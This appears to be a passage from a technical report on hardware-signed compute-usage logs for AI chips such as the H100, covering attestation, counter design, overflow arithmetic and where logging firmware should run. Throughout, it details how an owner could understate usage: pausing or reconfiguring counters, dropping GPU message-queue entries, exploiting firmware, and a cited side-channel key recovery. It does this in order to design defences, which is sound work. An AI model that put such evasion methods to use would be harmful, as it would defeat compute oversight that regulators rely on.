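| Was the GPU in a secure state? | Whether secure boot and the debugging facilities were on |
| How many operations has it performed? | Nothing |
| How long has it been running, and how busy was it? | Nothing |
| Which program did it run? | Nothing |
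| Where is it? | Nothing, apart from optional identifiers for its links to network switches |

No counter value, utilisation figure or running total appears anywhere in the list.

The blank in the last row also matters because the owner can pass the inspector's nonce over a network to a genuine GPU in another building and get a valid reply. The reply identifies the chip that signed it, which may not be the chip that did the training.

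### How the evidence travels

The H100 and its driver communicate through SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, a standard from the industry body DMTF. In SPDM, a requester asks a responder for certificates and measurements, and the two can then agree on keys for a protected session. In the H100, the driver is the requester and the GSP is the responder.

SPDM isn't specific to Nvidia. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG DICE Concise Evidence Binding for SPDM* matches DICE's terms and certificates to SPDM's, so an inspector might eventually use the same tools for accelerators from several makers. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support in February 2026 for authenticating devices on PCIe, the connection between a server's processor and its GPUs.

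A log entry sent through such a session would still need its own sequence number. Gu and colleagues examined the messages between the driver and the H100's GSP and found that the contents were encrypted, but much of the surrounding information was in plain text, including the pointers to the next message to read or write. They think an attacker on the host could change those pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands.

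### Other accelerators and a verified DICE

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and others, 2023) describes a confidential-computing design for the IPU, an AI accelerator made by the British company Graphcore. Gu and colleagues say that designers could customise the IPU's hardware more freely than outside researchers can customise Nvidia's GPUs. The design probably uses DICE for attestation, since the paper's lead author, Kapil Vaswani, also helped write a verified implementation of DICE. Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design for data-centre chips, also uses DICE.

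In *DICE*, Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) describe that implementation, which they call DICE* ("DICE star"). They wrote a formal specification of the start-up process and proved mathematically that their code follows it. They also proved that the code handles memory safely and resists attacks that infer secrets from its timing or its use of the processor's cache. Their work covers the part that creates certificates, where a mistake could let one firmware layer pass for another. They built DICE* into the boot firmware of a commercial microcontroller, the STM32H753ZI, where it had little or no effect on code size and start-up time compared with an existing unverified version.

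This is encouraging for a metering scheme, because every later signature depends on DICE, and proving this small program correct is evidently practical. The proof covers only the code, so it doesn't rule out a faulty chip or a manufacturer that copies secrets. It also doesn't cover the firmware that DICE measures.

### The claim an inspector may make

Today, a valid report from an H100 supports a claim about the chip's identity, firmware and settings, but not about its use. A future chip that signed its usage total would support a somewhat larger claim, provided the inspector had first checked that the certificates lead to the right root and none have been revoked, that the firmware hashes are on the inspector's own list of approved versions, and that the signed text contains the inspector's nonce.

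The inspector must also assume, because the signature can't confirm it, that nobody has copied the key or the secrets behind it, that the boot ROM and the DICE code worked as designed, and that the manufacturer certified only one key for chip 4,127, the one inside it. If all of this holds, the inspector can conclude that chip 4,127 started up with the approved firmware and then signed an entry that gives its work for the day as 3.28 × 10¹⁹ operations.

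## How can a correctly signed log contain false numbers?

In the hypothetical cluster, chip 4,127 ran at 40% of its peak that day and performed 3.46 × 10¹⁹ operations. Its signed entry of 3.28 × 10¹⁹ is 5% too low, although the certificates, firmware hashes and nonce are in order. The error must have occurred before the chip signed the entry. A dishonest owner could cause it in several ways, but an ordinary design flaw could also cause it. Nvidia's power readings are off by about this much on GPUs that nobody has tampered with.

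### Blind signing

Most of these errors end up in signed logs because of blind signing, a design mistake in which the component that holds the key signs whatever another component sends it, whether or not it is true.

Nikon ran into this problem in 2025. Its Z6 III camera could sign photographs under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), so that viewers could check where a picture came from. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which merges several pictures into one, could combine signed and unsigned photos into a single authenticated file. Adam Horshack, the camera owner who discovered this, then got a Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*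 (2025). He didn't need to extract the camera's key, because the camera itself signed the image, even though its sensor had never captured it.

Nikon couldn't simply close the gap and suspended the service, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. The suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates. Nikon later revoked every certificate it had issued before then, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, so honest photographers lost theirs too. If an inspector found a similar flaw in a GPU, true and false log entries would have equally valid signatures, and the inspector might have to discard the whole log.

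The best remedy is for the signing component to read the counter itself, over a connection that no other code can write to. It should also assemble the log entry itself, so that no other code can submit finished text for signature. If the chip's layout rules this out, the counting circuit could authenticate each value before sending it.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a version of this for the metering design that scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block allows or prevents computation nearby, and could also attest to the computations it has allowed, producing a distributed log. Ansari estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. But the blocks in that design only check licences, which they can do with public keys. To sign log entries, each block would also need its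 own secret or a protected connection to a block that had one. Giving every block its own secret would mean creating and certifying 100 million secrets for the hypothetical cluster.

A component that depends on another processor for its input can still make some checks. It can reject a running total that has gone down or has risen faster than the chip's peak speed allows, but a 5% understatement passes both checks.

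### Where errors get in

The table follows a number from the arithmetic units to the signature.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Work runs on units that the counter doesn't cover | Count every unit that can do useful arithmetic, or charge the others at their top speed |
| Counter | The host selects the wrong event, or pauses or resets the counter | Lock the settings before the host gains access; allow the counter only to go up |
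| Counter | The counter overflows between readings | Use a register too large to overflow during the chip's life |
| Read | Samples miss bursts of work | Keep a running total; if sampling is unavoidable, sample at random times |
| Read | Other code replaces the value before the signature | Give the signing component direct access to the counter, or authenticate values at the source |
| Formatting | The firmware applies a wrong unit or conversion factor | Sign the raw counts and let the inspector convert them |
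| Internal transfer | Messages go missing, arrive twice or change order | Authenticate a sequence number with each message; send running totals |
| All firmware stages | An attacker takes over approved firmware after its measurement | Accept very little input from the host; keep code and constants read-only; measure them again at random times |

### Work that never reaches the counter

A GPU has specialised matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, and slower general-purpose units. A designer might decide to count only matrix instructions. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites workload studies in which matrix multiplication accounts for more than 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models. But a counter that missed just 4% of the work would put the logged total for the hypothetical run below 10²⁵ operations,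 even if the owner were honest. A dishonest owner could lower the count further by moving some of the matrix work to the general-purpose units, though this would slow training.

The obvious defence is to cover every unit on the chip, although choosing which events to count involves other trade-offs. If a unit is rarely used and hard to count, the log could assume that it ran at top speed whenever it had power. This would slightly overstate honest owners' use, which is a safer error for an inspector than understating it.

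A total can also leave out some of a chip's identical units. Suppose the chip has 132 compute blocks, each with its own counter. If the firmware skips seven of those counters, the total is 5.3% too low. Each log entry should therefore give the number of counters included in its total.

A programmer can also choose what existing performance counters count. If someone switches a register from counting matrix instructions to counting a less frequent event, its numbers still look plausible. Someone can also pause a counter, and a pause of 72 minutes a day misses 5% of a steady workload. Monfared and colleagues state as a premise, without testing it, that a host with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, and that the H100 has no built-in sealed logging.

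O'Gara and colleagues would replace such counters with "secure meters", which users could reset only at permitted moments, such as when a licence is renewed. They leave open how to build one. A second counter could help by recording how long the first one has been active. In the example, it would show 22 hours and 48 minutes out of 24 hours, and the inspector would see the gap. The second counter would need the same protection as the first, since the owner could otherwise tamper with it too.

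A power cut is a special kind of reset. O'Gara and colleagues mention rounding the stored value up each time the chip starts, instead of using the capacitor to save the latest value, but they note that this is too coarse for an exact count of operations. It might still work as a penalty for restarting. If the chip backed up its total every hour and added an hour's work at peak speed (3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations) after each restart, no power cut could lower the total. One restart per chip during the month would add about 0.35% to the hypothetical run's recorded total, which an honest owner could probably tolerate.

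### A worked example of counter overflow

A counter of limited size eventually reaches its highest value and starts again at zero. Consider a hypothetical design in which each event stands for 4,096 operations and each of the 132 compute blocks has a 32-bit counter. At 40% of its peak the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so each counter records

4 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 4,096 ÷ 132 ≈ 7.40 × 10⁸ events a second.

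A 32-bit counter has 2³², or about 4.29 × 10⁹, different values, and it therefore wraps after

4.29 × 10⁹ ÷ 7.40 × 10⁸ ≈ 5.8 seconds.

Suppose the logging firmware reads the counters every 10 seconds and subtracts the previous reading from the new one in 32-bit arithmetic. The result is correct if fewer than 2³² events occur between readings, even if the counter wraps past zero. But each counter records 7.40 × 10⁹ events in 10 seconds, so the subtraction misses one full cycle of 4.29 × 10⁹ events and the firmware reports only the remaining 3.10 × 10⁹, or 42% of the work. For the whole cluster, the log would show about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 1.04 × 10²⁵.

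The inspector couldn't repair this log with a single correction factor, because the error depends on the chip's speed. At 20% of peak, the counters wouldn't count through their full range in 10 seconds, and the log would be correct. At about 46%, they would count through it almost exactly twice, and the chip would appear nearly idle. A test on a lightly loaded chip could therefore miss the flaw.

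Reading the counters more often helps, but the interval must be shorter than the time they take to wrap at the chip's highest speed. At full speed these counters wrap after 2.3 seconds, so a five-second interval, which is safe at 40% of peak, would fail. The readings would also have to happen on time, and an owner might be able to delay the logging firmware by keeping its processor busy. A flag that the hardware sets when a counter wraps would show the inspector that counts were missing, but not how many times the counter had wrapped. The simplest remedy is a 64-bit counter, which would take about 790 years to wrap at 40% of peak.

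### Sampling errors in Nvidia's power readings

Outside researchers have studied Nvidia's power readings closely. These readings are a poor substitute for a count of operations, but they show how telemetry can go wrong even when nobody interferes with it.

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs. They recorded the readings from nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line monitoring tool, while running a program that switched regularly between high and low power. For the GPUs in their own laboratory, they also measured the true power consumption with a meter between the power supply and the card.

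On the A100, the generation before the H100, the tool produced a new power value every 100 milliseconds but averaged only 25 of them, so it missed power use during the other 75. In one test, an A100 ran the same code four times within 325 milliseconds, and the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. When the program's pattern repeated every 100 milliseconds, the error in the energy estimate had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Inserting short pauses reduced this to below 5%, because the 25-millisecond window then fell on different parts of the pattern.

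The H100 has the same measurement gaps in its "instant" setting. Its default setting averages over a full second, which leaves no gaps but responds slowly. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that Nvidia's GPUs still provide only about ten new values a second, which has forced researchers to make their test programs run several orders of magnitude longer.

Yang and colleagues also found an error of scale. Nvidia's documentation promised accuracy to within 5 watts, but the errors were proportional, mostly within 5% of the reading. That is up to 35 watts on a 700-watt GPU. The likely cause is the small resistor that the board uses to measure current, since manufacturers make these only to a certain tolerance. (Overclockers already alter this resistor to get round a GPU's power limit, so the owner can falsify a reading before it reaches any firmware.)

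In a large cluster, these scale errors might mostly cancel out. If each chip's error were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −5% and +5%, the average error over 10,000 chips would typically be about 0.03%. Yang and colleagues warn that cancellation isn't guaranteed, and a batch of resistors that all erred in the same direction would prevent it. But on each GPU, the reported power was almost perfectly proportional to the true power. An inspector could therefore measure each chip once with an external meter and correct its later readings, provided nobody altered the board afterwards.

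A digital event counter has no resistor, so it avoids the scale error. If it runs continuously, it also avoids the blind spot, because work done between two readings stays in the total. A log that relies on occasional utilisation samples still has the blind spot, and an owner who knew the schedule could let the chip idle whenever a sample was taken.

Infrequent samples can still give a good estimate if their timing is unpredictable. If a chip spends 40% of a 30-day month at full speed and the rest idle, random samples averaging one every two minutes would give 21,600 readings, and the estimate would typically be within about 1% of the truth. The chip or the inspector would have to choose the times in a way the owner can't predict.

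### A correct count with the wrong meaning

Firmware can turn a correct event count into a false number of operations. The number of operations in a matrix instruction depends on the size of the matrices, so firmware that always multiplies the instruction count by 4,096 will be wrong for some programs. Counting conventions also differ. AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step. If the rule counts this step as two operations and the firmware counts it as one, the number in the log will be half what it should be.

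The manufacturer normally supplies the conversion factors, and an inspector from a rival country might not want to rely on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that an untrusted chip designer could state false performance specifications. An inspector could test the factors by running programs with a known number of operations and comparing that number with the count the factors produce.

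It would also help if the chip signed the raw counts, with a code for each type of event, and left the conversion to the inspector. Anyone who later found a mistake in a conversion factor could then recalculate the old totals. If the log contained only converted figures, they would need to know which instructions each chip had run, which would no longer be available.

An operation count can also be ambiguous because chips do some work twice. During training, they often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again when needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations while its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both figures can be accurate, but if the rule doesn't specify which one counts, a developer could pass off hidden training as recomputation. Counting every operation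 is easier to verify, because an instruction counter can't distinguish a repeated multiplication from a new one, but the legal threshold would then have to allow for the higher figures.

### Between the counter and the signature

Other code on the chip may be able to change a reading after the firmware has fetched it, even if the firmware checks its input. If the firmware checks a value in shared memory and then fetches it again to sign it, other code can alter the number in between. The firmware should copy the value once into private memory, then check and sign that copy.

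Readings may also have to travel between processors, in which case the unencrypted message pointers in the H100's confidential-computing mode would matter. The GSP and the kernel driver exchange encrypted messages through two queues in unprotected server memory, one for commands to the GSP and one for its replies. Gu and colleagues found the pointers by examining this memory from the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, where they assume the attacker would be.

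They write that reordering, repeating or dropping commands in this way "may partially undermine execution integrity", but don't report carrying out such an attack. They told Nvidia about their findings and recommend encrypting the surrounding information as well.

Usage readings presumably don't take this route at present, because Nvidia disables the performance counters in confidential-computing mode. The following example, about a future log, is an inference from the finding. Suppose the GSP used the reply queue to report each hour's work to logging software in a protected virtual machine that the inspector had approved. If the host could make that software skip one message a day, and the software didn't notice the gap, the log would miss 1/24, or 4.2%, of a steadily working chip's operations. Across the hypothetical cluster, this would reduce the logged total to 9.94 × 10²⁴ operations,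 just below the EU's threshold. The host could also replace a busy hour's report with a repeat of a quiet hour's. It wouldn't have to break the encryption to do either.

The attack would matter only if the owner couldn't change the receiving software, because an owner who controls the driver has the session keys and can invent a reading.

Two changes to the design would remove most of the danger. The GSP could send a running total instead of the last hour's work, so that each message would also cover any earlier ones that went missing. It could also put a sequence number in each message, which the receiver would authenticate and check. The H100 already uses a similar counter for its copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU's memory. Both sides advance the counter with every transfer and use it in the encryption, so an old message fails the integrity check if someone resends it.

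Gu and colleagues also found that SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so the signals it sends to report a finished task are unprotected. They discuss this in connection with wiping memory, but it suggests a risk for metering too. If a counter resets when such a signal reports that its last value was safely stored, a forged signal would erase a count that hadn't been saved. A counter that never resets doesn't have this weakness.

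### Firmware taken over after its measurement

An attacker who takes control of the logging firmware while it is running can produce almost any of these errors, and the hash from start-up will still be correct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several ways to show that firmware has been continuously present on a chip. One is an update that makes secure boot infeasible to disable. Another is a hardware counter that records each firmware swap. Inspectors could also request attestation at random times and require a quick reply, or use electricity meters to confirm that the chip ran without interruption.

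These methods mainly help against an owner who replaces the approved firmware between inspections. A random attestation request would expose an exploit only if the chip hashed its memory again instead of returning the hash it computed at start-up. A separate circuit would have to do the hashing, since firmware that an attacker controls could return the old hash.

A fresh hash can reveal tampering with code and constants, which should never change, but not with running totals and message buffers, which change all the time and have no reference value. The designer should therefore keep as much as possible fixed. If the logging firmware's conversion factors are in memory that the hardware makes read-only after start-up, an exploit can't change them from 100% to 95%. The hardware can also block any code outside the approved region from running. An attacker might still misuse the approved code,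 but would have fewer options if the only input the firmware accepted from the host were a fixed-length nonce.

It also helps if the counter keeps a running total that the firmware can read but not change. The owner then has to keep the exploit working, because the log will show the true total again as soon as the firmware runs normally. Suppose the log understates chip 4,127's work by 5% for 30 days and the exploit then fails, perhaps after an update. The next daily entry will include that day's real work plus all the work left out over the previous 30 days, and it will show the chip running at 100% of its peak for 24 hours.

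## Should the usage counter be fixed in hardware or built from existing performance monitors?

In the last example, the log eventually exposed the owner because the firmware could read the running total but not change it. Ordinary performance counters lack this protection. Chip makers let software control them so that programmers can choose what to count, start and stop the count around one piece of code, and clear it before the next test. A metering scheme can either lock these controls or add a new counter without them.

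### How a configurable monitor works

A performance monitor has a control register and a counting register. The control register holds a code that selects an event, along with bits that start and stop the count. The counting register goes up each time the event occurs.

A modern Intel core, for example, has three counters that each count one fixed event, such as completed instructions, and four programmable counters, according to *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019). Software can choose from hundreds of events for the programmable counters, but only the operating system's kernel can configure them. A program can read a counter at any time, or the kernel can have the processor interrupt the program after a set number of events and save all the counter values.

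Programmers often want to count more events than there are counters. Profiling tools then use multiplexing, where several events take turns on one counter and the tool scales up the results. If four events share a counter equally, the tool multiplies each count by four. An owner who knew the rotation could run a chip at 38% of its peak while the counter was recording matrix instructions and at 40.7% the rest of the time. The chip would average 40%, but the log would show 38%. A usage meter therefore needs its own counter, which leaves one fewer for programmers.

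Intel's fixed counters each count one event that software cannot change, but the kernel still initialises them, as it does the programmable ones. A usage counter would also have to prevent software from pausing, clearing or overwriting the count.

### How accurate are the counters?

Das and colleagues tested counters on three generations of Intel processors. They used 21 small programs from an earlier study, each simple enough that a person could work out by hand how many instructions it should execute. They ran each program 100 times and compared the average count with the results of two software tools that follow a program one instruction at a time.

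The software tools gave the expected numbers, while the hardware counters were usually slightly too high. In another test, a loop that wrote to memory a million times should have executed 2,000,007 instructions. The counter showed 2,000,252, or 0.012% too many. Das and colleagues traced the excess to page faults, which interrupt a program when it uses memory the operating system hasn't yet made available.

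They also did the same job with a single instruction that repeats itself a million times. The expected count was 1,000,007, but the counter showed 253. It probably counted the whole repetition as one instruction. That would make eight instructions in all, and about 245 page faults would account for the rest. The circuit may have worked as Intel intended, but anyone who used the number to measure work would be wrong by a factor of almost 4,000. Fixing the event in hardware wouldn't have helped, since Intel's fixed counters already record completed instructions.

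Das and colleagues focused mainly on software that uses counters to detect malware and other attacks. They reviewed 41 security papers, all of which recommended counters. Only four acknowledged that counts can differ between identical runs, and none tried to correct for it. A variation of 1–5% can make such detectors unreliable, and an attacker can deliberately cause page faults to distort the count.

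A usage log avoids some of these problems. Attack detectors must separate one program's events from those of other programs on the same core, while an inspector wants the total for the whole chip. Extra page faults don't help an owner who wants a lower number. The repeating instruction is more worrying because it does a lot of work but adds very little to the count, and a dishonest owner would look for something similar on a GPU.

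The error rates for Intel's processors don't carry over to GPUs. Yang and colleagues' study of Nvidia's power readings covered more than 70 GPUs, but it tested a sensor, not an event counter. An inspector could test a GPU's counters with a calculation of known size. Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers by the standard method takes

2 × 8,192³ ≈ 1.10 × 10¹² operations.

If each matrix instruction performs 4,096 operations, the count should go up by exactly 268,435,456. The inspector would have to repeat the test with other matrix shapes, number formats and instruction types, because the largest error on the Intel processors appeared only with particular instructions.

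### A sketch of a fixed usage counter

Suppose the designer of the hypothetical chip adds a usage counter to each of its 132 compute blocks. The main design choices are which events increase the counter and by how much.

The same electrical signal that lets a matrix instruction store its result could also increment the counter, so that no result could be stored without being counted. An instruction that failed and restarted would be counted once, when it succeeded. A failed instruction must leave no partial result behind, or an owner might find a way to use uncounted work.

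The counter needs a separate register for each number format. AI chips can typically do about twice as many operations in the same time when the numbers are half as long, so an instruction that performs 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers might perform 8,192 on 8-bit numbers. If the log counted both as 4,096, the total would be 5% too low for a developer who did a tenth of their operations in 8-bit format. The counter should also include whole-number formats, because a chip could do part of a training run in them, and a counter that recorded only floating-point instructions would miss that part.

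Some chips can also exploit sparsity by skipping multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a regular pattern. An instruction might then do the work of 8,192 operations while performing only 4,096. The rule has to specify which number to count, and the counter should record sparse instructions separately so that the inspector can use either.

Each block needs nine registers, eight for the four number formats with and without sparsity and one for arithmetic on the general-purpose units. At 64 bits each, they won't overflow during the chip's life. If each bit takes about 50 transistors, including the circuit that adds to it, the registers in all 132 blocks take about 3.8 million transistors, less than 0.01% of the 80 billion in an H100.

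The logging firmware would read the registers through a connection that can't carry writes. The hardware should copy all the registers at the same instant, so a reading doesn't mix older and newer values. The manufacturer would also have to disable the factory test circuits for these registers, because those circuits can usually write to almost any register on a chip.

The total also has to survive a power cut. Besides the backup methods described earlier, O'Gara and colleagues mention burning a tiny fuse for each increment, which nobody can reverse. This suits only slow counts, so the chip could burn one fuse for every 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, a day's work at peak speed. Three years at full speed would use 1,095 fuses. An owner who erased the stored total once could then hide less than a day's full-speed work, but one who could keep erasing it before the next fuse was due would never burn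 a fuse.

### The case for existing monitors

The main proposal for using existing counters comes from a 2024 paper by Kulp and colleagues, published by RAND, an American research organisation. According to Ansari, the paper notes that the H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on its connections to other chips. It suggests adding logic that sets a maximum value according to a licence. In a related RAND scheme, a GPU would drop to 1% of its performance once its licence expired.

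If firmware can supply the extra logic, GPUs already in data centres could meter usage without new silicon. A fixed counter would take much longer. If its design began at the end of 2026 and the estimates that Ansari cites are right, it would not be widespread until some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a technical report, argues that guarantee processors should be deployable by 2027 to be most useful.

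Firmware can also correct mistakes. If an event missed some of the work, an update could select another, provided the chip had a suitable one. But many events are specific to one processor design, so inspectors would have to repeat their accuracy tests for each generation. Das and colleagues found that this lack of portability was one of the main reasons researchers in some fields avoided counters.

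### The case for a fixed counter

A fixed counter leaves the owner fewer ways to interfere. Nobody can switch it to a less frequent event or pause it for 72 minutes a day, because it has no circuit for either. The inspector also has less to review. With a configurable monitor, the inspector has to check every piece of code that can write to the control register, and check again after each firmware update.

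The main objection to a fixed counter is that nobody can correct it after manufacture. This matters less for number formats, because a chip's arithmetic units support only the formats that the designer built in, and the designer can include a register for each. Supporting a new format in hardware requires a new chip, which can have a new counter. People can still correct mistakes in converting counts to operations, as long as the chip keeps the raw counts.

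Changes in software are harder to deal with. Programmers might find a way to train models on a part of the chip that the designer left uncounted because it seemed useless for training. No update could recover work that the counter never recorded. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that new training methods may change which quantities regulators need to track. Recording a few extra quantities, such as traffic between chips, would provide some protection and take up little space on the chip.

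### Is adapting existing counters really the weakest option?

Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest of the three metering designs against a hostile owner, because firmware interfaces give access to them and Nvidia designed them for debugging. This assessment is based on the literature, not on an attack on an H100.

The first reason applies to current chips, but new firmware might remove it by selecting the event at start-up and then blocking the host's access. The H100 has a firewall that could help block that access, but Nvidia disables the performance counters in the mode that uses it. The RAND proposal probably depends on whether firmware can keep the counters running while the firewall blocks the host.

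The second reason is harder to remove, because firmware can't add an event that the chip has no circuit to detect. Programmers aren't trying to fool a debugging counter, so it can be useful even if it misses a rare type of instruction. The Intel results show how large such a gap can be.

Even if a performance monitor is well locked, the firmware can still change its settings. An attacker who exploited that firmware could pause the count, and any work done during the pause would never be counted. With a fixed counter, the same exploit could produce false log entries, but the true total would still be on the chip.

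| | Monitor as it is today | Monitor locked by new firmware | Fixed counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the event or pause the count? | Probably the host | The firmware | Nobody |
| What survives a firmware exploit? | Possibly nothing | Possibly nothing | The true total |
| How can someone correct a bad choice of event? | Change a setting | Update the firmware | Build a new chip |
| When could it be in wide use? | Now | After a firmware update, if the hardware allows it | 2032–2034 |

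Ansari's ranking therefore seems right, although good firmware could narrow the gap. Where the stakes are higher, Ansari recommends guarantee processors instead, but these may also need counters. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the idea, lists performance counters as a possible input to such a processor. If the owner could pause those counters, the total could be wrong even if the processor were in a sealed enclosure.

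Regulators could also use the two approaches in sequence, starting with locked monitors while chip designers add fixed counters to a later generation. CNAS (2024) proposes a similar sequence for chip security in general, in which the next step is devices that show evidence of tampering and later generations add stronger protection.

### What counters can reveal

A counter that is always on may also expose secrets. *CounterSEVeillance* (Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on AMD server processors with SEV-SNP, which protects a customer's virtual machine from the cloud provider's host software. AMD leaves the performance counters visible to the host. It argued that they could reveal which code was running but not the customer's data, which is what SEV-SNP is supposed to protect.

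Gast and colleagues examined 335 types of event and found that the host could observe 228 of them while a protected machine was running. They then interrupted the machine after almost every instruction and compared the counter values before and after. The changes showed which branch the program had taken at each decision. When a decision depends on part of a secret key, the host learns something about the key.

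The attack recovered a complete 4,096-bit RSA key, a type used for digital signatures, from a single signature in less than eight minutes. It succeeded with all ten test keys. In another test, it needed 31.1 guesses on average to find a six-digit one-time password, compared with about 500,000 for blind guessing. AMD confirmed the findings and planned to add protection by virtualising the counters. Intel's older SGX technology stops the counters while protected code runs, much as Nvidia does in confidential-computing mode.

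The risk from a usage log depends on who owns the secrets. A developer that runs its own cluster has nothing to hide from its own host, but may not want an inspector to learn how it trains its models. A cloud customer must also worry about the provider, whose host would relay the log entries and might read the counters directly.

### Coarse, cumulative readings

The AMD attack depends on observing what changes after a single instruction. A daily total reveals far less. At 40% of its peak, the hypothetical chip completes about 8.4 × 10¹⁵ matrix instructions a day, and the total doesn't record their order.

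Rounding would hide more. If the chip rounded its running total to the nearest 10¹⁷ operations, most jobs shorter than about four minutes at that speed would not show up in the rounded total. The error would never exceed 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per chip, or about 0.005% of a month's work, because the chip would round the running total each time and the errors wouldn't accumulate.

The hardware has to keep the readings coarse. If the firmware can read the exact count at any time, so can an attacker who takes it over. A counter fixed in hardware could prevent this by updating its readable copy only once an hour. Existing performance monitors are less suitable because programmers use the same registers for detailed measurements. Even hourly totals could reveal the size of a job that ran alone on a chip, so a log relayed by a cloud provider should also be encrypted so that only the inspector can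 read it.

Inspectors would lose some information if they received only a daily total. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using data such as power, network traffic and how busy the chips were. A daily total can't support this analysis. O'Gara and colleagues consider it an open question how much data a monitoring processor needs, and note that wider access increases the privacy risk and the number of ways to attack the system.

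Separate counts for each number format let an inspector correct a wrong conversion factor, but they also show how much of a model's training used 8-bit numbers, which a developer may regard as a trade secret. The chip could instead sign the total together with a single hash of the raw counts and a random number. The owner would keep the raw counts and the random number, and disclose them only in a dispute or when the inspector picked that chip for a spot check.

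## Which processor should read the counters and write the log?

A fixed counter can keep a true total, but some processor has to fetch that total, write the log entry and sign it. There are four places to do this in a data-centre server: the GSP, which runs the GPU's management firmware; a smaller security processor on the same chip, such as the FSP or SEC2; a separate processor on the board or in a sealed enclosure with the accelerator; and a protected environment on the host's CPU. Logging is a small job, and most of these processors have much more access than it needs and many other duties.

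### A minimal reading path

The fixed counter sketched earlier has nine registers in each of 132 compute blocks, or 1,188 registers holding about 9.5 kilobytes. Once a day, a logging processor would copy them, add the inspector's nonce, a sequence number and the chip's identifier, and sign the result. A simple microcontroller could do this in well under a second.

A sound design needs four rules:

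- The counters connect to the logging processor by wires that can only carry readings out.
- Neither the host nor the management firmware can write to the counters, to that connection or to the logging processor's memory. The host can leave a nonce in a mailbox of fixed size and collect the finished entry from another.
- The logging processor signs only values it has fetched itself, and has no command for signing anything else.
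- Log entries have their own key, which signs nothing else.

The separate key prevents confusion between log entries and attestation reports. If one key signed both, an owner might request a report with a nonce that made part of it look like a log entry. The inspector can also revoke the separate key without giving up the chip's identity.

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish trusted execution environments, which run arbitrary programs in isolation, from small cryptographic modules that do little more than hold keys, encrypt and sign. They think such a module, combined with secure meters, might be enough to count operations without a full trusted execution environment. A mathematical proof of correctness would also be more realistic for a module this small.

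These rules don't stop the management firmware from switching the logging processor off. On the H100, for example, the GSP starts SEC2, so an attacker who controlled the GSP could delay a logger on SEC2 for hours. The delay wouldn't hide any work if the counter kept its own running total and preserved it through power cuts.

### Logging in the management firmware

The GSP is probably the processor best able to monitor the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, quotes a description of the GSP as having "full access to everything in the GPU". That presumably includes write access to existing performance counters. Even if the GSP couldn't write to the counter, the logger would run on the same processor as the management firmware, so a bug in that firmware could let an attacker change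 an entry before the GSP signed it.

All the management firmware would therefore become part of the trusted computing base. Nvidia doesn't appear to publish the firmware's size, but Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command, which gives some idea of how much it does. The owner controls the driver that sends those commands, so they can look for one that the firmware handles badly.

The attraction of this placement is that it might work on chips already in use. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes firmware for "offline licensing", in which a chip stops working when it has used up its allowance. The chip would work as follows:

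1. After secure boot, it looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence. Each licence names one chip, has a serial number and a number of clock cycles, and carries the regulator's signature.
2. If it finds no valid licence, it refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles as it runs. When the allowance reaches zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

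Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 2 gigahertz would use up in 5.8 days. Three years of continuous use would therefore take 189 licences. The chip could record each used licence by burning a fuse, but Petrie guesses only tens or hundreds of spare fuses may be available. With 50 fuses, each licence would have to last about three weeks to cover the same three years.

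In the basic version, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. This inconveniences honest owners, but it is a safer failure than that of an ordinary usage counter, where a power cut can erase a record of work.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they are a good proxy for time in use. But they don't track operations well, because a chip that is switched on but waiting for data goes through cycles as fast as one working at its peak. For the hypothetical cluster, an inspector would learn little more from a cycle count than the number of chips and days. For a usage log, the same firmware would have to read a different counter.

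The design requires firmware verification, secure permanent memory, and rollback protection, which prevents the owner from reinstalling older firmware. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has all three, and estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, though the design exists only on paper. Petrie also warns that an owner might tamper with the signal wires, and recommends comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if their readings differ. In a log, a mismatch could instead mark the entry as suspect, and the owner would have to explain it.

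### Logging in a security processor on the chip

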